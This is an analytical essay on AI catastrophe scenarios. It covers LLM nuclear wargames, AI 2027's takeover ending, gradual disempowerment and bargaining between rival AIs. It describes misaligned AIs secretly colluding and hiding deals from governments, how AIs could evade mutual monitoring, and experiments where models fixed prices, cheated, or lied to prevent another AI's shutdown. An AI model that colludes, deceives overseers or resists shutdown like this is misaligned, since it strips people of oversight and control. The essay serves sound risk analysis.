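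GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines should worry commanders most. In games without a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of the time. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

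An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it too cautious, if anything. Armies do most of their testing in peacetime, so a long record of sensible advice might be a poor guide to what an AI would recommend in a crisis. Claude did what it announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its early record would have badly misled an opponent who trusted it, though Claude was not deceiving its own side.

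Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and a model could win by crushing its opponent. An article in War on the Rocks points out that wargames traditionally produce data about people, who bring their professional beliefs and tolerance for risk to the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between AI players representing two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. If the cause is how researchers set up the games, it might not affect the advice AI gives outside them.

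Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has had similar results. Futurism quotes her as saying it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". Hoover also runs games with people. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes one from autumn 2025, in which political staffers and China specialists in Washington played senior Chinese generals in an imaginary Taiwan crisis set in May 2026.

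In that game, an AI-enabled defensive system caused the crisis to escalate out of control. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is one player's account of one session, and the Americans in the room could only guess how Chinese generals would think. But even cautious commanders accept delegating defence to automatic systems, because these can respond faster than people. The other side may not be able to tell a defensive system's mistake from a deliberate attack.

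RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* proposes using AI to explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it, while people still make the decisions. Governments could do this in peacetime, before any crisis, when they have time to ask several AIs and challenge their answers.

### Why leaders might refuse

Leaders have good reasons to keep weapons under central control. A general who can launch missiles without permission could threaten the government, and a system that launches by itself could start a war by accident. In the 1960s the United States put coded locks on nuclear weapons in Europe so that the troops guarding them could not use them without authorisation. Soviet planners later considered a fully automatic system to strike back if the leadership was killed. The system they built, Perimeter, left the final step to officers in a bunker.

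Fear of a coup could make a leader either less or more willing to hand authority to AI. Xi Jinping has removed most members of his own military commission, and a leader who trusts so few generals may be just as wary of an AI trained by a software company. But a reliably obedient AI would never join a coup, and if Xi believed he had such an AI, he might prefer it to his officers.

According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), nuclear automation could make threats more effective even without any gain in speed. An enemy might doubt that a president would retaliate after American cities were destroyed, because retaliation would save nobody. An automatic launch system would remove that doubt, as long as the enemy knew about it.

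Handing authority to AI would appeal most to a weaker nuclear power that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike. A country with many submarines at sea would gain less from it. The handover would also remove anyone who could recognise a false alarm, as in Flash War 1a. In Payne's games, conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats highly credible, although all the players were AIs.

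### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The arrangement in Flash War 1a would break that commitment, unlike the one in 1b, where officers make the decision. The statement sets no limit on how much AI may contribute to the warnings and advice that officers act on. In 2025 Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether AI belonged in nuclear command and communications.

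For other weapons, the main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, from 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive all of this review except the legal part. A great-power crisis would almost certainly qualify, so the deputy secretary could waive the review just when commanders were under the most pressure to delegate.

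In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race. He wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and he told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. OpenBrain's committee uses much the same reasoning about Agent-4, though Hegseth wasn't writing about an AI that anyone suspected of sabotage.

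A company can refuse to supply AI for a weapon, but it can't stop a government that has another supplier. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI says the agreement bars its AI from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a change of policy could loosen the limit.

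China also officially holds that people should keep control of weapons, but it wants to ban only a narrow category. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started, so a drone swarm that people could shut down would apparently be acceptable.

Chinese military writers disagree about how much to delegate to AI. In 2017 Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, predicted that battles would become too fast for the human brain and that people would have to give most decisions to machines. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed the work of Chinese defence scholars in 2024 and found others who stressed that AI is unreliable and needs human oversight. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army is another reason for caution. Even so, an American planner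 could quote Chen as evidence that China will delegate, and a Chinese planner could quote Hegseth about the United States. The generals in *AI 2027* hear about the other side's plans from Agent-5, but real generals could make much of the same case from published documents.

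## How industry and regulators come to depend on AI decisions

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, governments put an AI in charge of building weapons as well as controlling them. The Production Web ends with a similar dependence, but no government plans it, because companies hand over their own management to AI one at a time.

### Zones where AI plans production

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 because both want weapons faster than ordinary industry can supply them. In these zones the government waives its usual rules and an AI decides what to build. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to the zones for very high pay. An AI called Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of building a factory. Some of the factories make weapons or consumer goods,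 but most make machinery for more factories.

Everyone has a sensible reason to take part. The government gets weapons, the investors expect large returns and the workers need jobs. But none of them can judge the plans, because Agent-5's designs are generations ahead of anything people have built. A safety inspector in a zone would have few rules to enforce and would need Agent-5 to explain the machines.

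The zones also outlast the emergency. Governments waived the rules for an arms build-up driven by fear of the other side. The treaty of 2029 ends the build-up, but governments then allow more zones all over the world. Money is enough to keep the zones growing, since the old ones are full of robots and the early investors have become trillionaires. In 2030 the AI easily gets permission to build in areas where people live.

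Real special economic zones have spread in a similar way. China created its first four in 1980 and offered similar terms in 14 coastal cities in 1984. People planned those zones, and the Communist Party stayed firmly in charge. The precedent therefore suggests that successful exemptions spread, but not that governments lose control of them.

### How many robots the ending needs

By the end of 2028 in the story, the zones produce a million robots a month. *AI 2027* doesn't give a figure for mid-2030, when the AI kills almost everyone, but it is possible to work one out for any rate of growth. If monthly output starts at *r* and doubles every *T* months, the number of robots built over the next 18 months is

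*N* = *r* × (*T* / ln 2) × (2^(18/*T*) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With *r* at one million and *T* at 12 months, this is 1 million × 17.3 × 1.83, or about 32 million robots. The result depends heavily on *T*.

| Output doubles every | Robots built by mid-2030 | Monthly output in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32 million | 2.8 million |
| 7.5 months | 46 million | 5 million |
| 3 months | 270 million | 64 million |
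| 1 month | 380 billion | 260 billion |

*AI 2027* says that a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, and that the zones grow even faster because they trade with the human economy. It has economic growth speeding up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 32-fold, over a few years. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so that speedup would cut the doubling time to about seven and a half months.

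To survive without people, the AI needs enough robots to run its power stations, mines and chip factories. A robot that works around the clock works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. If it also works as fast as a person, 32 million robots can do the work of about 130 million people, compared with an American workforce of about 170 million. The AI wouldn't have to feed or house anyone, so even the slowest rate in the table might be enough if the robots could do every necessary job.

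The landscape at the end of *AI 2027* would require much faster growth. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean, and it then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Even 270 million robots would be less than a fifth of the number of motor vehicles in the world today, which come nowhere near covering the land. Output would have to double in well under three months. *AI 2027* suggests that this could eventually happen, since populations of some plants and insects double in weeks. Slower growth would probably postpone the killing, because the AI in the story kills people when they get in the way of its expansion. But it wouldn't make people any safer once the robots could manage without them.

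Materials are the most obvious limit. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, so a million a month would be 22 times that rate. Car factories could help reach it, since they already make more than 7 million vehicles a month. *AI 2027* compares the zones to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. At 64 million robots a month, though, robot output would be eight times today's vehicle output, and the world would need new mines, smelters and power stations.

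In the story, the zones address this by making mining equipment and solar panels in advance. But robot production can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest essential part. If factories can double their output of motors every three months but the supply of magnets only doubles every year, robot production will double every year once the stocks run out. A superintelligent designer might find a substitute for the magnets, but its raw materials would still have to be mined and refined. If a war had burned down Taiwan's chip factories, the robots would lack processors too.

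*AI 2027* supports its one-year doubling time by pointing out that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But producing cars is different from producing another factory, and the cars need steel, glass and electricity from elsewhere. A one-year doubling therefore assumes that the whole supply chain can reproduce itself that fast.

### Why it hardly matters who automates first

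*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes Critch's story of the Production Web, in which competition alone keeps companies automating and nobody waives any rules at the start. Competition is the robust agent-agnostic process in this story, and such a process tends to recover from interruptions. If one company puts human managers back in charge, its rivals take its customers until it automates again or shrinks.

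It also makes little difference which jobs a company automates first. Suppose it takes ten days to fill an order, six for managers to approve it and four for engineers to design it. Automating the managers first cuts the time to four days, and automating the engineers first cuts it to six. Either way, the people who remain now account for the whole delay, so a rival that automates those jobs too can deliver faster.

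Banks and strict governments face the same pressure. The ending is the same whether the banks lose the companies' business, as in version 1a, or automate to keep it, as in 1c. In both, even the companies' own boards eventually can't tell whether the companies serve people or just keep them content.

The order of events would matter a great deal if governments acted together before they depended on the companies. None of Critch's four versions includes this, so they don't show whether it would work. Critch thinks people can change the process by building AIs that strongly prefer not to push people aside, or by reducing the competitive pressure. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary. He also notes that companies sometimes race to improve safety, and he likes the idea of a market in which regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI.

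### Christiano's objection and Critch's answer

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, challenged the story in the discussion under Critch's post. He agreed that competition would make companies produce and reinvest as much as they could. But he argued that an automated company loyal to its shareholders would do the same, and then give them the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, it would make sure the shareholders had some. Christiano asked why such a company would stop serving its owners, and why its AI chief executive wouldn't warn the board about what was happening.

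Critch answered that the board would have told the AI to stop consulting it. At first the board and the AI meet regularly, which keeps the AI close to what the directors want. Then the directors notice that the meetings make their company slower than its rivals. The AI may warn them that it will serve them less well without guidance, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree on a limit, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

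Christiano didn't accept that an AI like this was aligned. If it pleases its owners with each decision while drifting further from what they want, it has the fault that alignment research is meant to prevent. He also doubted that looking after people would cost a company much. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99 per cent of their income and a more generous one reinvests 95 per cent. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the generous investor's share would have fallen by only about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is only about 31 per cent.

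Critch was willing to call the companies in his story misaligned, and agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early period, when a small gain in speed could let ruthless companies overtake the others before anyone organised against them. He also said he should have made clearer that the story is about a failure to bargain. Christiano agreed that well-aligned AIs wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining, and that better coordination would make people more likely to use aligned systems.

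Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, sided with Christiano. He argued that honest superintelligent advisers would warn the American and Chinese governments that they were heading for extinction, and that these governments could force their companies to slow down. He thought the two countries might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out at 10 per cent or more this century.

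Critch explains convincingly why boards would stop checking each decision. If an AI can close a deal in a minute and approval takes a day, a rival that skips approval can close more than a thousand deals while the directors consider one. But a board doesn't have to approve deals to remain in control. It can set the company's aims once a quarter and collect the profits with little delay to the business, and an AI that wanted to serve its owners would let it. So Christiano is right that the deaths at the end require a worse fault in the AIs than acting too fast. If the AIs are like Agent-5, Critch's argument is much more worrying, because the boards have already removed the checks that might have exposed that fault.

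### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. In their view, companies serve people partly because they need workers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

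Governments would then get their money from AI companies. The paper compares them to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Automated police also can't refuse to fire on a crowd, as human officers sometimes do. Rivalry between countries makes this harder to resist, because a country that relies on people for defence or regulation could fall behind one that gives AI more power. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make them depend on AI even more.

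Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and share out the money, would shift the problem elsewhere, because citizens would come to depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped depending on them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson finds the economic argument unconvincing. People would still own the companies after wages disappeared, so the income would go to people, though perhaps very few. He also asks how the few dozen people who run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would lose power if their AIs were aligned. They could ask a truthful superintelligence where their rivalry was leading, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe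 from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among people. He adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be good, since people often decide badly.

One of the paper's co-authors gave a partial answer in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, saying that even AIs that represented their clients faithfully might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. If several small states in an arms race each had a superhuman diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement or compete to be the first to make an irrevocable threat. The co-author wasn't sure which was more likely. In a crisis between Washington and Beijing, Davidson's small group of leaders would have much to gain from a deal but little reason to trust each other.

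Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people in gradual scenarios are too passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that reinforce one another but few that counteract them. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Countries would also differ. European employment protection might soften the shock, and the Communist Party could restrict AI in China more tightly than Washington could in the United States. Jedlička thinks *AI 2027*, with its arms race, may be closer to reality in this respect.

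But resistance often fails. The loom-breakers' direct effect was short-lived. Jedlička also expects AI to create a bloc of employees, suppliers and investors who would defend it because their incomes depend on it. In the special economic zones, people who have lost their jobs to AI build its factories.

### Why going back becomes so costly

A shutdown in version 1c would mean civil war because of the same kind of bloc. Many separate decisions create this situation. A step that one company could easily undo may be almost impossible for a whole economy to undo at once. For example, a bank that regrets automating can hire staff from other banks, but if every bank has automated, nobody has recent experience of the work.

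The time needed to replace an AI makes this dependence harder to end. Suppose AI plans a country's food deliveries and the government wants to give the job back to people. The government needs six months to train enough planners, but shops hold only a few days' supply of fresh food. It would have to keep the AI running during the training, and a misaligned AI would have six months' notice that it was being replaced. If a rival were also threatening war, officials would have a defensible reason to delay the change until the crisis was over.

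Crises can also settle choices that would otherwise have stayed open. Jedlička notes that American railways used more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War. The Union's victory sped up the spread of one width, which became the standard. After that, a railway that chose a different width would have lost easy connections to the rest. A wartime government that chose one company's AI to plan production could create a standard in the same way, even if another AI would have been safer.

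### What companies and governments have handed over so far

By late 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman Crunches the Layoff Math* (2026). In computing and publishing the share was above 60 per cent. Using AI is much less than depending on it, and these figures count even a plumber who lets AI write invoices. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies saw any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. If companies without AI were already failing in large numbers, as they do in the Production Web, companies that use it would probably be reporting bigger gains.

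AI companies are further along. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Agents can run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. An engineer who once read every line would now have eight times as much to read, so either people check each line less carefully or AI does some of the checking.

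Google DeepMind published a more reassuring figure in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how much judgement that person exercised, and it may include changes where someone typed one instruction and accepted the result. DeepMind's chief also gave AI more credit in the November interview that The News International reported.

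Governments have loosened some rules to compete in the race. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to exempt more data-centre construction from full environmental review and to offer federal land for it. That month Hegseth also cancelled policies that restricted the purchase of small military drones, and he let colonels and navy captains buy them directly. In September Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the European Union's rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months, largely to help European companies compete. This closely resembles version 1c, in which strict countries relax their rules to keep up.

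These measures make it easier to build the data centres and weapons that a handover would require, but they leave people in charge of planning production. Governments could also restore most of these rules fairly easily, whereas they would find it much harder to remove an AI that ran the resulting factories.

### Whether a crisis would hurry institutions along

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect this gap between what AI can do and what people let it do. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A government can count the robots a zone produces much more easily than it can judge whether a plan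 that produces so many is good for the country.

A crisis would weaken part of this argument. In normal times, companies wait for evidence that AI is profitable and regulators wait for evidence that it is safe. In a war, the government can promise to buy whatever a factory makes and suspend the rules that slow it down. During the Covid pandemic, regulators authorised vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, although vaccines had usually taken many years. Special economic zones go further by bypassing existing institutions instead of waiting for them to change. In *AI 2027*, new medicines move through the American drug regulator at record speed in 2028, but still painfully slowly, while the zones advance much faster.

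But even a government with unlimited money and no rules has to wait for people to build things and learn to use them. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941, and the plant didn't reach a rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. Agent-5 might shorten that by telling each worker exactly what to do. Much of the disagreement between *AI 2027* and Kapoor and his co-authors is about whether it could cut three years to a few months, which nobody has tried to do this way.

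Ford also managed to switch back. It stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and was making them again by July 1945, before Japan surrendered. Its managers and workers still knew how to build cars, and the government wanted the war economy to end. People in Agent-5's zones would find it much harder to switch back, because they follow instructions for machines they have never understood, and most of the officials who could order a return rely on Agent-5 for advice.

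## Whether the rivals' AIs would make a deal with each other

By early 2028 in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the people who could stop Agent-5 get much of their advice from it. Only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, really understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it isn't loyal to people either and would do the same if it could. If it told the Chinese government, Beijing could warn other countries and refuse to disarm. If the two AIs fought, each would need its own country's factories and soldiers, which would give people some leverage and a good reason to examine both AIs closely. Instead, the AIs agree to support each other against humans, and DeepCent-2 doesn't expose the handover.

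### What the AIs agree to

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. Consensus-1 has no rival and inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs that designed it, though the two governments think it will want both countries to flourish.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the 2026 scenario, includes two deals between AIs. In October 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent gives its AI, Deep-1, a stolen copy of Agent-4 to learn from. Deep-1 is misaligned, as Agent-4 is, and the two AIs arrange something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs work together throughout DeepCent, so neither can seize power without the other. Agent-4 shares its knowledge of algorithms, and Deep-1 becomes so much more capable that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

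In December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 negotiate a deal with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to people. Deep-2 gets the rights to 50 per cent of outer space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 looks after the other 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Humans keep control of Earth. Elara-3 reports the whole deal to the White House, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about the accompanying arms-control treaty. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, enforces both the treaty and the secret division of space.

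*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a simpler deal in version 1d of Critch's Production Web. Three automated organisations are covering the planet with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five others a day until it runs out of resources. One organisation pulls ahead, but the organisations divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors to avoid conflict. Each then fortifies its own sector in case the others attack later.

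### Why rivals usually prefer a bargain to war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when both would save lives and money by agreeing at the start to whatever the war would settle. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *c*A and *c*B. War is then worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives A a share between

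*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B.

As long as war costs anything, there is a range of peaceful deals that would leave both sides better off than fighting. For example, two people can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so they both gain from any split that leaves each with more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to two AIs that want resources. War would destroy chips and factories that either could use, and outer space is easy to divide. An AI that insisted on the whole Earth would be harder to bargain with, but Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can usually offer something else in exchange.

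Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why states with rational leaders still go to war. One is private information. If both people in the example felt sure of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about how well the Japanese army could fight. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it. Powell (2006) describes the resulting dilemma, in which a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the state that makes it.

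The other explanation is inability to commit. A state growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* argues that both problems, especially this one, create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence.

DeepCent-2 has this problem with Agent-5. It is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and by the middle of the year Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses in every field. Suppose DeepCent-2 has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight now and a 1 per cent chance a year later, and that it would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting now is then worth 20 per cent of the stakes to it. Agent-5 can promise it 25 per cent, but a year later DeepCent-2 would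 be too weak to object if Agent-5 gave it nothing.

*AI 2027* doesn't explain what protects DeepCent-2 between this agreement and the arrival of Consensus-1 in 2029. The arms build-up might, since it gives each AI an army that could make betrayal dangerous. If so, the weapons the two governments order for protection against each other also help their AIs trust each other.

In the Production Web, dividing up territory may serve the same purpose. The fastest organisation will fill its sector first, but then it can't keep growing without attacking a fortified neighbour. Fearon shows that a large advantage for whoever strikes first shrinks the range of bargains that will hold, while an advantage for the defender widens it.

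### How a joint successor would make promises binding

Consensus-1 is meant to spare the two AIs from relying on each other's promises. They would design it to carry out their agreement, then let it replace them both, a few data centres at a time. *AI 2027* assumes that by then the AIs know how to give a superintelligence any goal they choose, including following a treaty. If one side backed out when 30 per cent of its computing power was already running Consensus-1, it would have to fight that 30 per cent as well as everything on the other side. Hiding a few data centres would be risky too, because the cheater's own converted systems would look for them.

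This works well if the two sides are about equally strong. If each started with 100 units of computing power and one backed out after both had converted 30 per cent, it would have 70 units against 130. But in August 2027 of the story, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10. If computing power alone decided the fight and those shares still held, Agent-5 could back out at the same point and still have 49 per cent of the world's total against 31. It would be bound to the deal only after converting about 43 per cent of American computing power. DeepCent-2 should therefore insist that the Americans convert nearly half of theirs before China starts.

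DeepCent-2 also has to make sure that Consensus-1 has the agreed goals, even though a much more intelligent rival is helping to design it. OpenBrain's staff failed at a similar task when Agent-4 designed Agent-5. DeepCent-2 may be better at spotting tricks than they were, but a big difference in ability makes this kind of deal less believable. The deal in the 2026 scenario is more plausible in this respect because its three AIs are fairly close in ability, though even they aren't entirely confident that they have built the split of space into Consensus-1's goals.

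AIs might also be able to trust each other by reading each other's code. Game theorists have studied programs that cooperate only if they can see that the other program will do the same. Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends this work to programs with private information, which can reveal what they know on the condition that the other program won't take advantage of it. In principle this would deal with both of Fearon's obstacles, but each AI would still need to know that the code it had been shown was the code its rival was running.

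People can't read a modern AI in this way, so they are at a disadvantage in any such negotiation. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that private information and inability to commit are especially likely to cause trouble between AIs and humans, partly because people struggle to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works. If two AIs can verify each other's promises but people can't verify either AI's, each AI may find the other a safer partner than its own government. In *AI 2027*, both governments accept a treaty that only the AIs understand. In the 2026 scenario, the highest levels of the American government know about the secret split, but the Chinese government doesn't.

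### Whether the humans got a good price

In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent, and most of that chance depends on turning people against each other. They still get 75 per cent of space. The two AIs split this share 2 to 1 in Deep-2's favour because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which fits the idea that stronger parties get more. By the same rule, the human side should have kept about 90 per cent of space.

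Suppose the human side values an outcome in proportion to the share of space it gets. It wins a war with probability 0.9, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × (1 − *d*), so accepting 25 per cent makes sense only if

0.25 ≥ 0.9 × (1 − *d*),

which means that *d* must be at least 0.72. In other words, war would have to destroy about 72 per cent of everything the two sides are bargaining over.

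Even then, the AIs would get nearly all of the benefit of avoiding war. Fighting is worth at most 10 per cent to them, so they should accept anything better than that. If both sides gained equally from peace, the human side would always get at least half of space, however destructive the war. Elara-3 could have offered the AIs 40 per cent, which by their own estimate would have been much better for them than fighting.

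The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3, like the people it represents, would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. The other two AIs are much more willing to gamble. Risk aversion helps the deal only if it is extreme. The table assumes that the value of a share follows a power law, rising more and more slowly as the share grows.

| Value of a quarter of space, compared with all of it | Destruction at which accepting a quarter becomes rational |
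|---|---|
| 25% (no risk aversion) | 72% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 52% |
| 90% | None |

Moderate risk aversion hardly matters because the human side would probably win a war. If war would destroy nothing, the human side would accept a quarter of space only if it thought a quarter was at least 90 per cent as good as all of it. That view isn't absurd, since a quarter of the universe is more than most people could imagine using.

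A better defence of the deal is that people care about Earth. A war in 2027 could kill billions but would leave distant galaxies untouched. Suppose the human side gives a fraction *w* of its weight to the safety of people alive now and the rest to its share of space. If a war would kill half the population even if humans won, the deal is better than war when *w* is above about 54 per cent. Most presidents would probably give far more weight than that to people alive now.

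Elara-3 also may not know about the 10 per cent. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell it that they have immense numbers of conventional and biological weapons, and they have every reason to make the threat sound as bad as possible. If Elara-3 thought that humans had only an even chance of winning a war that would destroy half of what was at stake, accepting 25 per cent would make sense. The 75 per cent could be the result of a successful bluff.

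The scenario's author, Steven, considers it just as plausible that the deal collapses and a world war follows, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. One earlier draft of the ending left out Consensus-1 and another had it enforce a treaty that served many nations, but both drafts ran into problems. Steven took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two stories aren't independent evidence that AIs would settle their disputes this way.

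### Using AIs to check each other

If two AIs have different goals, people might be able to use one to expose the other. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that even superintelligent AIs needn't collude. He lists conditions that make collusion easier:

- There are only a few AIs.
- The plot can survive if some of them defect.
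- They have similar histories and aims.
- They can communicate freely.
- They deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do.
- They all know that these conditions hold.

People can make collusion between AIs harder by having many different AIs propose plans and others look for faults, limiting what each AI knows and whom it can talk to, and rewarding any that find a problem. A single honest critic might be enough to ruin a plot. Drexler points out that companies have practical reasons to work like this anyway, because competing proposals and independent criticism lead to better answers.

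In the 2026 scenario, for example, the American president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other in October. Over a week, they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Agent-4 casts enough doubt on the evidence to leave human experts unsure, but the president still shuts it down rather than Elara-3.

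Critics reply that the AIs would understand the purpose of such an arrangement. If twenty AIs far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating, it is rash to assume that people can design a situation in which they won't. Rivals can hate each other and still agree to exploit someone weaker. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide eastern Europe between them. But such deals can fail badly without anyone to enforce them, as this one did when Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

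Drexler has the better argument about AIs that work for one careful organisation, which can choose how many there are and what they can tell each other. But no such organisation controls both Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. Only two AIs are in their deal, and they can talk to each other through the diplomacy they conduct for their governments. They may also be quite similar, because DeepCent built on the stolen Agent-2. In the 2026 scenario the rival AIs are even more closely related, since Deep-1 is a retrained Agent-2 and Agent-4 is a later model from the company that made Agent-2.

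A great-power crisis also makes a defector less likely to ruin the AIs' scheme. If Beijing announced that its AI had caught Agent-5 deceiving the American government, many people in Washington would assume that China wanted to slow them down. DeepCent-2 would gain little by speaking up, and it might draw attention to itself. An honest AI inside the American government would have a better chance, as Elara-3 does. But officials would have to keep it separate from the leading AI and continue listening to it after it became the less capable of the two.

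### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested language models for collusion, though always with far less at stake. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to make money. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded competitors to fix prices. The same model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and overcharged one that was short of stock. This fits Fearon's account quite well, because the model made a profitable deal and cheated where nothing stopped it.

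Models sometimes protect each other without any obvious gain. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues gave leading models tasks that could lead to another AI being shut down. Some models lied or interfered to prevent it, though nobody had asked them to. They did this more for an AI that had cooperated with them before. These models don't need to share a long-term plan with the other AI, and they may just be imitating human loyalty. Either way, an AI that someone relies on to report another could fail to do so.

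Experiments on bargaining between AI models have had mixed results. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models play games in which each player submits a program that the other can read. Some models wrote programs that cooperated, but others wrote deceptive ones even though the other player could read them. If superhuman AIs never made concessions, like the models in Payne's nuclear crisis games, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would be more likely to fight than to design a successor together.

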